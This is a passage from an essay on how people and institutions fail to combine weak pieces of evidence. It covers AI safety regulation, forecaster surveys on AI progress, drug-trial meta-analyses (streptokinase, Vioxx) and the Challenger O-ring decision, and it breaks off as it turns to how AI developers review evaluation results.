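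Casper and colleagues are more convincing when they distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or commission outside risk assessments. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including whistleblower protection and reports on how people use a model after its release.

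A process rule usually has a low action threshold because it does little harm if it proves needless. If that harm is a hundredth of what the rule would prevent when the danger is real, the threshold is about 1%, and a regulator with a prior of 5% should adopt the rule before seeing any test results. An opponent could reply that fifteen sets of paperwork are more work than one, that the burden would fall hardest on small companies, and that the information gathered could lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised some of the most demanding measures, and that any later regulation would still require people to find the evidence persuasive. Their first answer is about leading developers, although Bengio and colleagues also list safety frameworks from smaller ones, such as Magic and Cohere.

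The two camps are closer on process rules than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that Bommasani's group also called for a registry, evaluations, red-teaming and incident reports, but criticise it for not saying what regulators should do to achieve these. By 2025, Bommasani and many of the same co-authors recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices and protect independent researchers from legal action. The disagreement over costly measures, such as blocking a release, is harder to resolve. A regulator can reasonably wait to impose these only if the evidence is likely to arrive before the harm does.

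## How to tell under-reaction from waiting

A safety board that has failed to combine its results can look the same from outside as one that is waiting on purpose. Suppose a board has an action threshold of 50%, has received five positive results and has done nothing. Its members may still think the chance of danger is 9.5%, or they may put it at 62.7% and be waiting for a far better test they expect next week. To tell which, an observer has to find out what the members believe without inferring it from what they do. There are four ways to try.

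### Multiplying a reviewer's own ratios

The most direct way is to ask the reviewer how likely the capability seemed before testing, how likely it seems now, and how many times more often a model with the capability would produce each result than a model without it. The observer then multiplies the reviewer's prior odds by the reviewer's own ratios and compares the answer with the reviewer's current estimate.

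A reviewer who starts at 5%, gives each of the five results a likelihood ratio of 2 and reports 30% has probably misaggregated, even if the ratios are wrong, because those inputs imply 62.7%. A reviewer who starts at 5%, uses ratios of 1.5 and reports 29% has combined the results correctly but may have misjudged the tests. A reviewer who uses ratios of 2 and is waiting on purpose should report close to 62.7% and be able to explain the wait.

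Small errors in the ratios can spoil this comparison. If a reviewer thinks of a test as having a ratio of 2 but says 2.5 when asked, the product of five such ratios implies a probability of 83.7%, and the reviewer's correct estimate of 62.7% looks far too low. The students who judged painted sticks one at a time exaggerated slightly more than this reviewer. The observer also has to ask for each ratio given the earlier results. If the tests have a correlation of 0.5, the second positive result has a ratio of only 1.23, and an observer who counted it as 2 would wrongly conclude that a careful reviewer had under-reacted.

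Timing matters even more. After an accident, everyone knows which warnings were important, and reviewers are likely to remember them as stronger than they seemed at the time. The product of the remembered ratios will then be too high, and the old estimate will look unreasonably low by comparison. To avoid this, reviewers would have to write down each ratio when the result arrives, before anyone knows the outcome.

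### Showing the results together

An observer could also give one group of reviewers the five results month by month and a similar group all five in one report. Reviewers who combine evidence correctly should reach the same estimate either way. Reviewers who compare each monthly result with the original 5% should give a higher estimate when they get all five results at once.

The format shouldn't affect reviewers who are waiting on purpose, provided both groups expect the same further tests. If the report arrives after testing has ended, those reviewers have no reason to keep waiting and will act. Someone who looked only at decisions might think the report had corrected a failure to add up the evidence, so it is safer to compare the probabilities reviewers state.

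Both groups may give the same estimate and still be wrong. Laboratory participants underreacted to whole samples as well as to single signals. *Divisible Updating*, a theoretical paper, studies rules that give the same answer however the evidence is divided up, and some of these rules underreact. Someone who always forms the right belief but states a toned-down version of it would pass this test.

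The groups can also differ for a legitimate reason. Reviewers who see five results side by side may notice that the tests share questions, and would then be right to give a lower estimate than the monthly group. Safety boards are small, so if their members start from different priors, the gaps between their estimates could easily hide any effect of the format.

### Naming the trigger in advance

Before testing starts, the observer can ask which results would make the reviewer act. A reviewer who is waiting on purpose should have an answer. With the costs used earlier, that answer includes five positives in a row, and the reviewer should act if they arrive. A reviewer who misaggregates might agree beforehand that five out of five would be alarming, because the question has them consider the results together. The same reviewer does nothing when the results arrive one at a time and none seems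 to change much.

However, a reviewer who sets a trigger in advance may combine imaginary results as badly as real ones. They might ask for nine positives when five would be enough, and then stick to nine. A reviewer who doesn't act when the trigger is met hasn't necessarily made an error either, since they may have learned in the meantime that harmless models often test positive too. To tell a good reason from an excuse, an observer needs to know what the reviewer learned and when.

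People can also react less to a result than they said they would because they had imagined stronger evidence than they got. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post, describes a known flaw in conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an economic downturn if the Democrats win an election. We usually want to know what the victory would cause, but the forecast also reflects everything else that tends to accompany it. Similarly, someone asked to imagine that a model passes a hard test may assume that AI has advanced in every area. If a model later passes because the answers had leaked, that person can reasonably react less than they promised.

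### Looking for predictable revisions

If a reviewer can foresee raising their estimate next month, they should raise it now. In the five-result example, when the estimate is 5%, the next test has a 31.5% chance of a positive, which would raise the estimate to 9.5%, and a 68.5% chance of a negative, which would lower it to 2.9%. The weighted average is 5%, the same as the current estimate. An upward revision therefore shouldn't make another upward revision more likely than this calculation implies.

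Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, examined revisions to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, the revisions were positively correlated, meaning that forecasters who had raised a forecast tended to raise it again. *Economic Forecasts*, a later study of growth forecasts for 14 major economies from 1990 onwards, also found extremely smooth revisions, so forecasters did not call a recession until fairly late in the year it occurred.

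Misaggregation could produce this pattern if people absorb part of each piece of news immediately and the rest later. Deliberate waiting shouldn't, because a waiting reviewer's estimate moves immediately and only the action comes late. But revisions can be smooth for other reasons. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* examined about 1,200 adjustments from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, which would also happen if they disliked looking inconsistent. A panel's average can also move smoothly because its members update at different times.

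Some misaggregation would barely show up. The biased reviewer with average laboratory errors reaches 47.3% after five positives instead of 62.7%. Even an observer who knew the correct figure would expect the sixth test to raise this reviewer's estimate by only about one percentage point. The 15-point shortfall would become clear only when someone learned which models had the capability.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) developed the method of comparing how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls, which Augenblick and later co-authors applied to betting and option prices. When people underreact to signals, their beliefs move too little for the certainty they gain, and when they overreact, their beliefs move too much. Base-rate neglect also causes too much movement, but *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin,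 2019) shows that it leaves beliefs too moderate on average. So if a reviewer's estimate is too low but swings with every result, base-rate neglect is a more likely cause than underreaction.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% too much movement. We would expect too little movement from people who revise too slowly. The excess may be partly because much of the news about a distant event is weak evidence, and people also overreacted to weak evidence in the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues.

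### Why one history proves little

A reviewer who handles the five-result example perfectly revises upward every time, by more each time, and so seems to be catching up with the truth too slowly. But judged by movement, the same reviewer seems to overreact, because their beliefs have moved by a total of 0.08 (the sum of the squared changes) while their uncertainty has risen from 0.05 to 0.23 instead of falling.

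The reviewer has made no mistake. The run of results is unusual, since only about 6 models in 1,000 would produce it. Investigators are likely to find such runs because they usually study cases where the danger turned out to be real.

Very erratic beliefs can be suspicious even in a single history. Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. But nobody can show from one history that a person's beliefs moved too little. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe during the campaign. Each quiet day raises his chances slightly, so if he wins, a perfect forecaster will have made a long series of tiny upward revisions.

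The remedy is to collect many histories. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, combines forecasts of different events when there are only a few of each. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A Bayesian reviewer who starts at 5% and eventually learns the truth contributes an average of 0.0475 per model, so reaching 3 would take more than sixty models. Even then, the test could easily miss a mild bias. In one set of simulations, people gave each signal 85% of its proper weight, and the signals were more informative than those in the running example. The test detected the bias in only 25% of datasets with 30 histories and 63% of those with 100.

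The test can detect a reviewer who gives the evidence too little weight, but a reviewer who ignores every result will pass it. If 5% of models are dangerous and the reviewer puts each model's chance of being dangerous at 5% until the truth is known, their beliefs look just like those of a Bayesian who received no evidence.

### What would change forecasters' minds

A survey from August 2025 is similar to asking for the trigger in advance. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records on general forecasting questions. Participants estimated the probability that AI progress would triple in speed. This meant that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured by how much extra computing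 power would have had the same effect.

The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The participants then imagined tests in which AI did better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended research projects. Given that result, the median was 20.5% among the experts and 18% among the superforecasters.

If each median were one person's belief, the superforecasters would be treating the result as evidence with a ratio of 2.5, slightly stronger than one positive in the running example. The experts would be giving it a ratio of 1.03, which means almost no evidence. But a median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth, so it can stay the same even when several people change their answers. METR calls the findings only suggestive and warns that some of the combined figures are fragile.

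Both groups agreed that they would learn little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that each take about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027. If a forecaster is 90% sure that a result will come, their current estimate already gives 90% weight to what they would believe after seeing it, so an estimate of 20% can rise to at most 22.2% when the result arrives. If forecasts don't change after a new record on RE-Bench, the forecasters may have already accounted for the result rather than under-reacted to it.

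The survey also asked about extreme consequences, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each of the four events, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When both groups assumed a threefold acceleration, their estimates rose by similar proportions, but the gap remained. Doubling a probability of 0.4% adds 0.4 percentage points, while doubling 18% adds 18. The superforecasters therefore seemed hardly to react, even though they may have found the evidence about as informative as the experts did.

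The published results give the effect of each hypothetical finding separately, so they don't show whether people would combine several findings correctly. To test this directly, researchers could ask people for a forecast given only one finding, then given only another, and then given both.

### Nine months of the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

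The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than that, and 11% lowered it by more than that.

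The 74% figure may understate how much the panelists revised their views, because one point is the difference between a credit card and electricity, and a panelist could move almost that far and still count among the 74%. The change looks larger when measured by the share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome, which grew from 38% to 53%.

We also don't know how far the panelists should have moved, since nobody recorded how strong they thought each piece of news was as evidence. Two surveys give only one revision per person, so we can't check whether successive revisions are correlated. And all 264 people reacted to the same nine months of news, so they provide much less evidence than 264 separate histories would.

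Another LEAP question looks more like evidence of underreaction. Panelists forecast the longest task that any AI model would complete with 80% reliability on METR's tests by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This was close to the year-end forecast, with more than seven months to go.

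A forecast of 3.4 hours implies that the record would double about every seven months. Since 2024, the equivalent record for 50% reliability had been doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, the record they were forecasting would have grown from 1.5 hours to more than 6 by the end of the year. The panelists may have been slow to accept the faster trend, or they may have expected it to weaken. One model's early result isn't enough to tell which, especially because records jump when developers release new models.

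### Forecasts that aren't quite probabilities

Critics have also questioned the wording of a LEAP question about progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objects that the survey offered only three scenarios, and that even the slowest, which included household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher, was close to human-level AI. One of the survey's authors replied that the question asked which scenario matched best, so the slowest scenario also covered slower progress, and that some people thought that scenario had already come true.

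The post's other objection is harder to rebut. The survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the Institute reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure. In December 2025, the Institute changed its report to describe the answers as predicted shares of the panel.

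This dispute affects what an observer can infer from revisions. A predicted share of votes has no fixed relation to a person's confidence, so a change in it can't show whether their confidence changed too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without further information, any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a Bayesian. The observer also needs to know how uncertain the person was at each step. The dispute doesn't affect the question about AI's importance in 2040. That question asked for the likelihood of each level, so the answers should provide this information if the Institute keeps repeating it.

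Forecast dates for AI milestones, such as those published by Metaculus, a public forecasting site, cause a different problem. They can keep moving back even when every revision is correct. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive before or after a date seven years away, and that it has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. If a year passes without the milestone, the correct date is again seven years away, one year later than before. The forecaster will keep moving the date back until the milestone arrives, which from outside looks like someone who is always too optimistic and never learns.

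### A year of forecasts about AI

Written predictions at least prevent people from claiming afterwards that they expected whatever happened. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says its members found it useful to record their forecasts for 2025 so they could compare them with events. Epoch AI reviewed that year's survey of 421 people. Most respondents were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

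| Measure | Value given at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
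| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were nearly right about two of the benchmarks and overestimated coding scores and public concern. If they were generally slow to react, they should have underestimated almost everything. Flawed problems may have lowered the coding scores. Epoch AI doubts this, partly because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, but leaked answers could explain some of those solutions.

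The forecasters did underestimate hacking ability and revenue, and their written explanations suggest why. Some thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. The revenue question used a figure for OpenAI that was already several months old. Epoch AI calculates that with an up-to-date figure, people who expected revenue to triple would have said $19.2 billion, which is closer but still far too low. Using an outdated starting point and misjudging what companies will publish are errors, but they are not failures to add up evidence.

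The median forecaster also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. This outcome by itself is weak evidence that 30% was too low, because a forecast of 60% would have given it only twice the probability. Epoch AI nonetheless counts the 30% forecast as an underestimate.

Better evidence that people revise too slowly is that different groups have erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reviews 38 questions from an earlier competition and finds that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. The institute's later survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, again suggests, from recent benchmark results, that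 the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These errors may share a cause, such as trusting an older and slower trend, so they are not fully independent evidence.

Forecasters don't have to decide whether to hold a model back, so deliberate waiting can't explain why their estimates are too low. Old data, a mistaken view of the trend, reluctance to state a dramatic number, and misaggregation could still explain it. None of these surveys asked forecasters how informative they found each new result and then checked whether their next forecast reflected the combined weight of those results.

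## Slow responses to accumulating evidence in medicine and spaceflight

Clinical trials leave a better record than surveys of forecasters, because each trial has a date, a number of patients and a count of deaths. A researcher can later put the trials in order, work out what they had shown together by any date, and compare that with when doctors changed their advice. Researchers can do a rougher version of this for the space shuttle Challenger using inspection records.

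### Pooling trials as they arrive

A meta-analysis combines several trials of a treatment into one estimate. A cumulative meta-analysis repeats the calculation after each new trial.

For each trial, the researcher divides the odds of dying among treated patients by the odds among untreated ones. This odds ratio is below 1 if treated patients died less often. The researcher then averages the logarithms of these ratios across trials, weighting each by one over its variance so that more precise trials count more. When the next trial reports, the researcher adds it and recalculates the average and its margin of error. If the trials disagree by more than chance would explain, a "random-effects" version of the method adds variance to every trial, which usually widens the margin.

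Suppose eight trials each find an odds ratio of 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.62. Each interval includes 1, so someone reading the trials one at a time would find every result inconclusive. Pooling the trials narrows the interval to 0.50 to 1.10 after four trials and 0.56 to 0.98 after eight, which excludes 1. Each trial favours a benefit of this size over no benefit by a likelihood ratio of only 1.32, but the eight together give a ratio of about 9.5.

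Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, applied the method to 15 treatments and preventive measures for heart attacks. Their main example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, which researchers tested in 33 trials between 1959 and 1988. The pooled reduction in deaths became statistically significant in 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients. The odds ratio was 0.74, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.92. Another 25 trials with 34,542 patients narrowed the interval but hardly moved the estimate. By a rough calculation, the first eight trials had a combined likelihood ratio of at most about 35, close to the 32 from five positives in the five-result example. (It is an upper limit because it assumes the size of benefit that best fits the data.)

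*Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) notes that the pooled benefit was highly significant by 1977, but that experts did not widely recommend such drugs until ten years later. Another 1992 paper, by Elliott Antman and colleagues, compared 30 years of textbook chapters and expert reviews with what pooled trials could have shown at the time. According to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, the comparison showed that the experts had overlooked both effective and dangerous treatments.

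This looks like misaggregation across a whole profession, but we don't know how strong the experts thought each trial was or how many of them they had read.

### How repeated pooling raises false alarms

With the usual 5% standard for significance, a researcher who tests a useless treatment once has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing again after every trial raises that risk. If the trials are of equal size, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% over five trials, 19% over ten and 25% over twenty. If all 15 heart-attack treatments had been useless and each had gone through ten trials, we would expect about three to look significantly helpful or harmful at some point. Wald's boundaries limit the risk of false alarms from repeated testing.

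Boesen and Gluud (2024) reanalysed the streptokinase trials with a stricter standard in a preprint, *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*. They calculated that conclusive evidence of a 20% reduction in deaths would require about 8,600 patients, and they demanded a more extreme result the further the total fell short of that number. The trials had included 2,432 patients by 1973, little more than a quarter of the number required. By this standard, the evidence became conclusive only when the ISAM trial ended in 1985. Experts therefore took about fourteen years to act on the evidence if we date it from 1973, but only about two if we date it from 1985.

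Boesen and Gluud also doubt that these trials should have been pooled. Some compared streptokinase with a placebo, some with no treatment, and eight with another drug, heparin. The trials counted deaths over periods ranging from three weeks to six months, and several had uncertain methods for assigning patients at random. When Boesen and Gluud kept only the trials that used a placebo or no treatment, the pooled benefit became borderline significant only after GISSI, a trial of almost 12,000 patients that ended in 1985. They conclude that GISSI and the even larger ISIS-2 were justified. Both work at the unit that developed this stricter method, and they didn't register their analysis plan in advance. However, their objection to the mixture of trials doesn't depend on the method.

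Researchers had pooled the trials before the advice changed. The ISIS-2 investigators published pooled results in 1982, when eight trials suggested a 20% reduction in deaths, and again in 1985, when they wrote that no plausible bias could account for the benefit. They still thought a large trial was needed to confirm it. Meta-analysis was new, and many doctors distrusted it. From 1982 on, therefore, the delay had more to do with doctors' reluctance to accept pooled results than with a lack of them. Failure to combine the evidence better explains the delay before 1982, although the evidence was also weaker then.

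### Rofecoxib and the naproxen explanation

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib in the United States in 1999, under the name Vioxx. A year later, a trial called VIGOR compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. According to US Food and Drug Administration files, patients on rofecoxib had five times as many heart attacks. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. It withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

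*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) pooled the trials in patients with chronic joint, bone or muscle disorders to find out when the drug's heart attack risk should have become clear. In the table, a relative risk of 2 means twice the risk of a heart attack, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect.

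| Trials included | Patients | Heart attacks | Relative risk | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All before VIGOR | 5,193 | 16 | not given | 0.86 |
| VIGOR added | 13,269 | 40 | not given | 0.07 |
| All by the end of 2000 | 20,742 | 52 | 2.30 | 0.010 |
| All by the end of 2001 | 21,432 | 64 | 2.24 | 0.007 |

"Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib: cumulative meta-analysis" concludes that Merck should have withdrawn rofecoxib (Vioxx) several years earlier than it did. By the end of 2000, the evidence that the drug increased the risk of heart attack had a likelihood ratio of at most about 28, which would raise a prior probability of 5% to at most about 59%. Since other painkillers were available, a fairly low probability of harm should have been enough to justify withdrawal.

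However, the argument was about how to interpret one striking result, VIGOR, and not about a long series of weak warnings that nobody had added up. There was no sign of danger before VIGOR, which contributed 24 of the 52 heart attacks by the end of 2000. VIGOR is strong evidence that the two drugs are not equally safe, but it can't show whether rofecoxib causes heart attacks or naproxen prevents them, because either would produce the same difference.

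Other evidence could help show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks, as Merck argued, or rofecoxib had caused them. For naproxen alone to explain the VIGOR result, it would have to prevent four in five heart attacks. Jüni and colleagues pooled 11 observational studies and found a reduction of only 14%, although most of these studies were published in 2002 or later. In their analysis of the rofecoxib trials, the relative risk of heart attack was 2.93 against naproxen but 1.04 against placebo, which is roughly what Merck's explanation predicts. The difference between these two figures could easily have arisen by chance, but the trials recorded too few heart attacks to rule out a real difference.

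Merck had also pooled its trials. One of its analyses found no increase in cardiovascular risk, and another found an increase only in comparisons with naproxen. Jüni and colleagues suggest that Merck diluted the increase in heart attacks by combining them with other outcomes. In their own data, strokes were about equally common with and without rofecoxib, and the relative risk was 2.24 for heart attacks but 1.55 for a broader measure that included strokes and some deaths. So someone who keeps a running total can still miss a danger by counting the wrong outcome.

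A trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel persuaded Merck. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports that the trial's 2,587 patients took either the drug or a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the result. Merck said that the risk rose only after 18 months of use. Jüni and colleagues dispute this because they found a relative risk of 2.33 in trials shorter than six months, but the confidence interval ran from 0.90 to 6.03, so the short trials alone could not establish that the risk rose earlier.

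Jüni and colleagues could not include every placebo-controlled trial that existed. Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 of these trials, published and unpublished, with 20,152 participants, HCPLive reports. By December 2000, 21 of the 30 had finished, and the risk of death or a heart or clotting event was 2.18 times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo, according to HealthDay. With data through June 2001, the estimate fell to 1.35, and by September 2004 it was 1.43. The early figure was right that rofecoxib raised the risk but overstated by how much. Pooled estimates are often too high when someone stops at the first alarming total, because chance tends to have inflated that total.

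Merck had conducted all these trials, so it could have combined their results when outsiders couldn't. It also had a financial interest in the naproxen explanation, since rofecoxib earned $2.5 billion in 2003. Such interests could affect the science too, as Merck-funded studies found more protection from naproxen than other studies did. The FDA held enough data for much of Jüni and colleagues' analysis, but the drug's US label mentioned only three trials. Merck's favourable interpretation and the FDA's lack of a combined total explain the delay better than errors in mental arithmetic do. Regulators now have statistical methods for monitoring drugs and vaccines continuously while limiting false alarms from repeated checks.

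### The flights left off the plot

Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's launch, NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, discussed a forecast temperature of 31°F. No shuttle had launched with its joints colder than 53°F. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and some engineers feared the rings would seal too slowly.

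Cherry's university handout *Challenger* reprints the introduction to a 1989 reanalysis by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. The introduction describes a plot the participants used that night, which showed temperature and the number of damaged rings for seven earlier flights with heat damage in the "field" joints. Damage appeared at both low and high temperatures, in a rough U shape, so participants concluded that the flight history contained no evidence of a temperature effect. They had left out the 16 flights without damage because they believed these flights contributed no information.

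All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. (The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident counts 20 warmer flights because it includes one whose boosters were lost at sea.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250.

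This calculation is a little unfair to the people on the call, because someone who has seen the data can choose the dividing line that makes the pattern clearest. A change in leak testing could also have explained the pattern. In early 1984, NASA raised the air pressure it used to check the field joints for leaks, which could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after that change. But among the 15 flights from then on, damage still occurred on all four cold ones and on only two of the 11 warm ones. The probability of that by chance is about 1 in 91.

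Each omitted flight was weak evidence that temperature mattered. Of all 23 flights, 16 (70%) had no damage, while of the 19 warm flights, 16 (84%) had none. An undamaged warm flight was therefore about 1.21 times as probable if temperature mattered as if it didn't. Treating that ratio as 1 is a very small error for one flight, but 16 such flights multiply the odds that temperature mattered by about 21. These rates come from the same data they are meant to explain, so the true figure is probably lower. Strictly speaking, the participants misperceived the evidence, because they thought the flights were uninformative, but the effect was the same as failing to add up weak evidence.

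Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure of a field joint, compared with at least 2% at 60°F. If those minimums were the true probabilities, waiting for warmer weather was worthwhile unless the delay would do more than about a ninth as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew. The estimate for 31°F is far from certain because it extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. But NASA didn't need to be certain to justify waiting, because a delay would do much less harm than losing the shuttle and its crew.

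Some engineers had already concluded, correctly, that the launch was unsafe. Thiokol at first advised against launching below 53°F, and its engineers kept objecting after its managers reversed that advice. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision knew about neither the advice nor the objections, and that they probably would not have launched if they had known all the facts.

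### How damage became normal

In 1977, long before that call, a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing. A NASA engineer, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them.

After more damage in early 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% as grounds for flying. In April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into a primary ring in a nozzle joint, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and also damaged the backup ring. Investigators concluded that the primary ring had never sealed and blamed a leak check done at too low a pressure. The booster project's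 manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it before every flight. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA and Thiokol responded to the damage by increasing the amount they considered "acceptable".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes how people at NASA repeatedly saw signs that something was wrong and came to treat them as normal. Reviewers used the previous decision as their standard, so NASA never compared the latest damage with the original expectation that there would be none.

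In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings did not seem urgent at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which suggested a repair had worked. Others seemed too unusual to happen again. Damage that recurred often enough became routine, and engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the problem was tolerable.

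Unlike misaggregation, normalisation changes the standard for what counts as a bad result, so the reviewer now assigns a likelihood ratio of about 1 to a result that would once have been a warning. Recording every flight wouldn't prevent this if the reviewer keeps revising the standard.

NASA probably also took too much comfort from its safe returns. If the joint would destroy the shuttle on either 1 flight in 20 or 1 in 1,000, each safe return has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95 for the higher rate against the lower. The 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster should therefore have reduced the odds of the higher rate by only about 70%. The shuttle could have a long record of safe flights and still be very dangerous.

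NASA might have noticed this if it had calculated such probabilities, but it resisted doing so. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

The Commission and Vaughan differ on who knew what. The Commission stresses that senior officials had not heard about important problems. For example, the chief of the astronaut office called the O-ring "the secret seal". Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history, but senior officials depended on the project engineers to tell them how serious it was. She calls this "structural secrecy", because the organisation obscured the danger without anyone hiding it. The two accounts are compatible if officials knew that the rings suffered damage but not what had happened on recent flights. Staff also mistakenly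 marked the constraint as closed in NASA's tracking system five days before the launch, so it didn't come up as an open problem at the final review.

NASA was also under pressure to launch on time because its funding from Congress depended on it. Vaughan notes that NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to fully investigate ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. In effect, the threshold for stopping was higher when the evidence was uncertain.

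In 2003, the shuttle Columbia was lost after foam struck it. NASA had a long record of foam debris from earlier flights. The investigators found the same organisational causes as in the 1986 Challenger accident. Vaughan worked on the investigation's staff and the investigators drew on her earlier research, so their agreement with her isn't independent confirmation. Still, a few individuals' mistakes in reasoning can't easily explain why the same pattern recurred with different people and a different part.

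### What other fields can learn from these cases

The most transferable lesson is to record results that show no problem, which the engineers' plot left out, alongside results that show one. An AI safety board should also decide in advance which outcome it will count and at what total it will act, because Merck's choice of outcome and NASA's changing limits both made a danger look smaller.

The calculations transfer less well to AI evaluations. The streptokinase trials all counted deaths, yet experts still disagree about whether to combine them. AI evaluations may have no common quantity to average. Doctors could also settle the question with a trial of 17,000 patients. An AI developer usually can't check a pooled estimate against thousands of real outcomes, and nobody would want to run such a check for a catastrophic risk.

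As with tobacco and climate change, the evidence proved right in all three cases, so these cases can't show how often a rising total of evidence is a false alarm. Egger and Davey Smith wrote their article to warn about a treatment that had seemed "effective, safe, simple" but wasn't. NASA found anomalies in many parts on every mission, and most never destroyed a shuttle. To choose a good rule for stopping, its managers would have needed to know how many of those other anomalies looked as bad as the O-rings did in 1985.

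## How AI developers review a series of evaluation results

A safety board can fail to combine its evidence even if no member makes a mistake. Suppose a board requires a likelihood ratio of at least 18 before it will act, the alarm boundary from Wald's method, but compares each result's ratio with 18 separately instead of multiplying the ratios first. In the five-result example, every positive has a ratio of 2. At each of five meetings, the reviewer reports the ratio correctly, the board correctly notes that 2 is less than 18, and work on the model continues, even though the five results together have a ratio of 32.

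Teaching the board's members Bayes' rule wouldn't help, since nobody has misjudged anything. Running more of the same tests wouldn't help either, because the board would still be waiting after fifty positives. A reviewer who makes the average errors found in laboratory studies, by comparison, acts one test late when the action threshold is 50%. The board would act only on a single very strong result, such as a positive from a test that flags 90% of capable models and 5% of harmless ones.

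Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rule this crude, but some ordinary ways of organising a review can have a similar effect.

### How a procedure loses track of the total

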